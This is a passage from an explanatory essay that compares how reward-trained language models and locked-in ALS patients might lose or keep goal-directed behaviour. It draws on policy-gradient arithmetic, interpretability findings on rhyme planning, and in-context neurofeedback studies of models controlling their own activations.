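Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models with rewards, make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. In the simplest version, with learning rate a and reward r, θ rises by a × r × (1 − p) after signalling and falls by a × r × p after waiting. If we weight each change by how often it occurs, we get:

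expected change in θ = a × p(1 − p) × (reward for signalling − reward for waiting)

If the reward is the same for both actions, the expected change in θ is zero. For example, with p = 0.88, a = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for either action, signalling raises θ by 0.012 and waiting lowers it by 0.088. The system signals about seven times as often as it waits, so the changes cancel out on average, though θ can still move up or down by chance.

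A patient whom nobody answers gets a reward of 0 whether they signal or not. Every update to θ is then zero, so a policy-gradient learner would go on signalling 88 per cent of the time forever. Many versions of the method first subtract the expected reward, so failure counts as worse than expected. But they subtract the same amount for both actions, so θ still doesn't change on average. One common method for training language models generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If all the answers fail, none is better or worse than average, so the model doesn't learn to give up.

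Value learning works differently. The system keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and updates it with the error-correction rule from earlier. It then chooses between the actions with a formula called softmax:

P(signal) = exp(value of signalling/T) / [exp(value of signalling/T) + exp(value of waiting/T)]

T determines how random the choices are. Suppose signalling starts with a value of 1 and waiting with a value of 0, T is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and nobody ever answers again.

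| Unanswered attempts | Value of signalling | P(signal), value learning | P(signal), policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Very many | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The value learner ends up choosing at random, like the woman in the active inference example. It also chooses at random if a nurse comes one time in five whatever the system does, because both values then settle at around 0.2.

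Penalising each signal changes the result under both rules. With a penalty of 0.25, the value learner eventually signals 38 per cent of the time, and the policy-gradient learner signals less and less because waiting now has the better outcome. The policy-gradient learner would then be slow to recover if signalling started to work again. At p = 0.01 its expected improvement per action is about 25 times smaller than at p = 0.5, because it rarely signals. Animals usually relearn an extinguished response quickly, so this simple rule is a poor model of them too.

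Developers often also penalize a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. If the rewards no longer depend on the model's answers, only the penalty still pushes the model in a consistent direction, back towards that earlier version. This is the closest equivalent to extinction in much of today's reward training, but the model would return to its earlier behavior rather than become inert.

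Losing rewards therefore doesn't make every reward learner give up, and Birbaumer's argument requires the brain to use a rule under which it does. Some evidence supports him, because certain dopamine cells fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like the error in the error-correction rule. But the patient would still want a nurse under such a rule, as in the active inference example.

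### Planning a rhyme

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found what looked like planning in one of the company's smaller language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that at the break between the lines, the model was already considering words to rhyme with "grab it".

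The researchers looked for features, patterns of activity inside the network that they could link to a concept. The features for "rabbit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit" instead. The researchers also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. In one case, a line about stacks of books became one about shelves "vibrant and green".

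Nachev and Husain objected to the tennis experiment on the grounds that a pattern of brain activity doesn't by itself show what a patient is doing. Researchers who study language models can also alter the pattern and see how the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why this step is needed. In three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, tested at more than ten sizes, Ma and Rui could read the rhyme of a couplet's second line from the network's activity at the line break, and more easily in larger models. They then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. The other models could have rhymed without a plan, for instance by using the last word of the first line when they reached the end of the second.

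Other tests give similarly mixed results. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), researchers could change the rhyme by altering activity at the line break in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the break after the first line, where a plan would be useful, but not after the second. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that altering the rhyme features of larger Qwen-3 models changed the last word, but the words before it didn't necessarily suit the new rhyme better. When the researchers gave the model those words without the alteration, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. A poet who planned to end on "rabbit" would normally prepare for it with the rest of the line.

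These experiments show that a text predictor can sometimes prepare a word several steps ahead. Training on prediction alone could encourage this, because human poets choose their rhymes in advance, and a model that does something similar will predict their lines better. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also received further training after pretraining, so the experiments on it can't show that learning to predict is enough to produce planning. The model's plan also has an effect, since each word it writes becomes part of the text it continues. In this respect the model is more like a locked-in patient who chooses to recall a holiday than one who tries to call for a nurse.

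### Neurofeedback for language models

The implanted German patient learned to change the firing of his brain cells by listening to a tone. Several groups have adapted this kind of training to language models. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. The researchers measured how each sentence affected the network's internal activity, or activations, along a chosen direction, and converted the result into a label of 0 or 1. After being shown up to several hundred labelled sentences, the model had to label a new sentence, write one to match a given label, or shift its activations while the researchers supplied the sentence.

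The models had some success at all three tasks. They did best when the direction corresponded to moral judgement, and worse when it had no obvious meaning and explained little of the variation in activity. Shifting the activations was much harder when the models couldn't choose the words. The models' weights didn't change, so any improvement came from the examples in the conversation. Ji-An and colleagues point out that people and animals in neurofeedback experiments usually train for hours or days, which gives the connections between their nerve cells time to change.

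A language model can change its activations by writing a different sentence, much as Miller's rats could have changed their heart rate by moving if he hadn't paralysed them. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, ruled this out by making the model repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100 based on its activations, but wasn't told what the score measured. They also argue that supplying the sentence, as Ji-An and colleagues did, may not be enough, because the model may have prepared a moral sentence, and traces of that preparation could remain in the activations after the researchers substituted other words.

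In one condition a high score meant, for example, that the activations looked more positive, in another it meant that they looked more negative, and in a third the scores were random. On the sentiment task, the activations of all four models drifted in the positive direction in every condition, even with random scores. Researchers who ran only the first condition could have mistaken this drift for learning. Aoki and colleagues compared the two opposite conditions in 120 tests, half of which measured activations and half whether the model called the sentence positive, moral or true. They found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 tests, 24 of them on the sentiment task, but the effects were all small. This is more than expected by chance, but the tests overlapped heavily, and Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models had no reliable control.

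Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. In their first experiment, five models wrote sentences to raise or lower a score. Sometimes the score came from the writing model's own activations, and sometimes from those of another model that processed the same sentence. Most of the 42 scores were designed to be hard to guess from the text. Each was scaled so that 100 points covered nearly all the variation in a reference set of sentences.

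After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores 24 points in the right direction and Qwen3.5-27B 11 points, compared with sessions in which the scores were random. The other three models hardly moved theirs. But the two successful models moved the other models' scores by similar amounts. They had evidently learned which sentences scored well, and that doesn't require special access to their own activations.

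In the second experiment, ten models had to repeat a fixed sentence for 30 turns. A model that could control its activations should score higher when told to raise them than when told to lower them. By the last turn, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest difference, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4, while the other seven models differed by no more than 0.2 in either direction. The effect in the two Qwen models appeared within a few turns and lasted, so it probably isn't noise. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores behave differently under the two instructions, and the largest model they tested had only 32 billion weights.

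These effects are tiny compared with the German patient's control, although the two scales measure different things. In one example, his tone had to move across at least 40 per cent of its range. But the models had only 30 turns and frozen weights, while he could practise for days and his brain could change. A fairer comparison would update the models' weights during training, which might let the seven that showed no control learn the task.

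A different approach is to change a model's activations and see if its reports about them change. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with Gemma and Llama models that had learned from labelled examples to report which of their internal "beliefs" was dominant. The reports often shifted with the activations, which the paper presents as preliminary evidence of self-monitoring. The intervention rules out the possibility that the reports were based only on the visible text. But everything a model writes depends on its activations, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model has a separate process for monitoring them.

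None of these experiments tests extinction, because the weights were frozen and the sessions were short. Researchers could test it by adapting the two-group experiment suggested earlier for paralysed rats, using two copies of an agent that are both still in training. The copy whose rewards didn't depend on its actions might learn a new task more slowly, as Birbaumer's hypothesis would suggest. But the result could depend on the researchers' choice of learning rule or penalty for drifting, and it would apply to patients only if their brains learn in the same way.

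### How patients differ

People with ALS had goals before they were paralysed. They had been thirsty, asked for water and got it, and they still get thirsty when they can no longer ask. A pretrained language model has never drunk anything or asked anyone for help, and it doesn't need anything that a nurse could bring. It also develops in the opposite order, because patients act first and then lose the ability, while a model learns to predict before its outputs have any effects. We therefore can't infer from a model's failures that a patient's goals fade, or from a patient's success that a predictor without a history of action has goals.

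Gondola kittens and children with severe spinal muscular atrophy are closer to a pretrained model in one way, because they lacked some kinds of action from early in life. But they could all still act in some ways, and their bodies had needs from the start. A language model has instead learned from a record of what people did and wanted. Because people have written about being thirsty, it may be able to describe a wish for water in detail without having any state that plays the role of thirst.

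This also makes a model's statements about itself hard to use as evidence. When the German patient asked for goulash soup, nobody had reason to suspect that he was only reproducing text he had learned. If a language model wrote that it felt trapped and unable to reach anyone, it might be reproducing what it had learned from memoirs like Bauby's. Ji-An and colleagues use words such as "thought" and "metacognition" for their models, but state that they don't mean to imply consciousness or equivalence with people. A model can prepare a rhyme or shift its activations by two points whether or not it feels anything, so we can't determine from these experiments whether it does.
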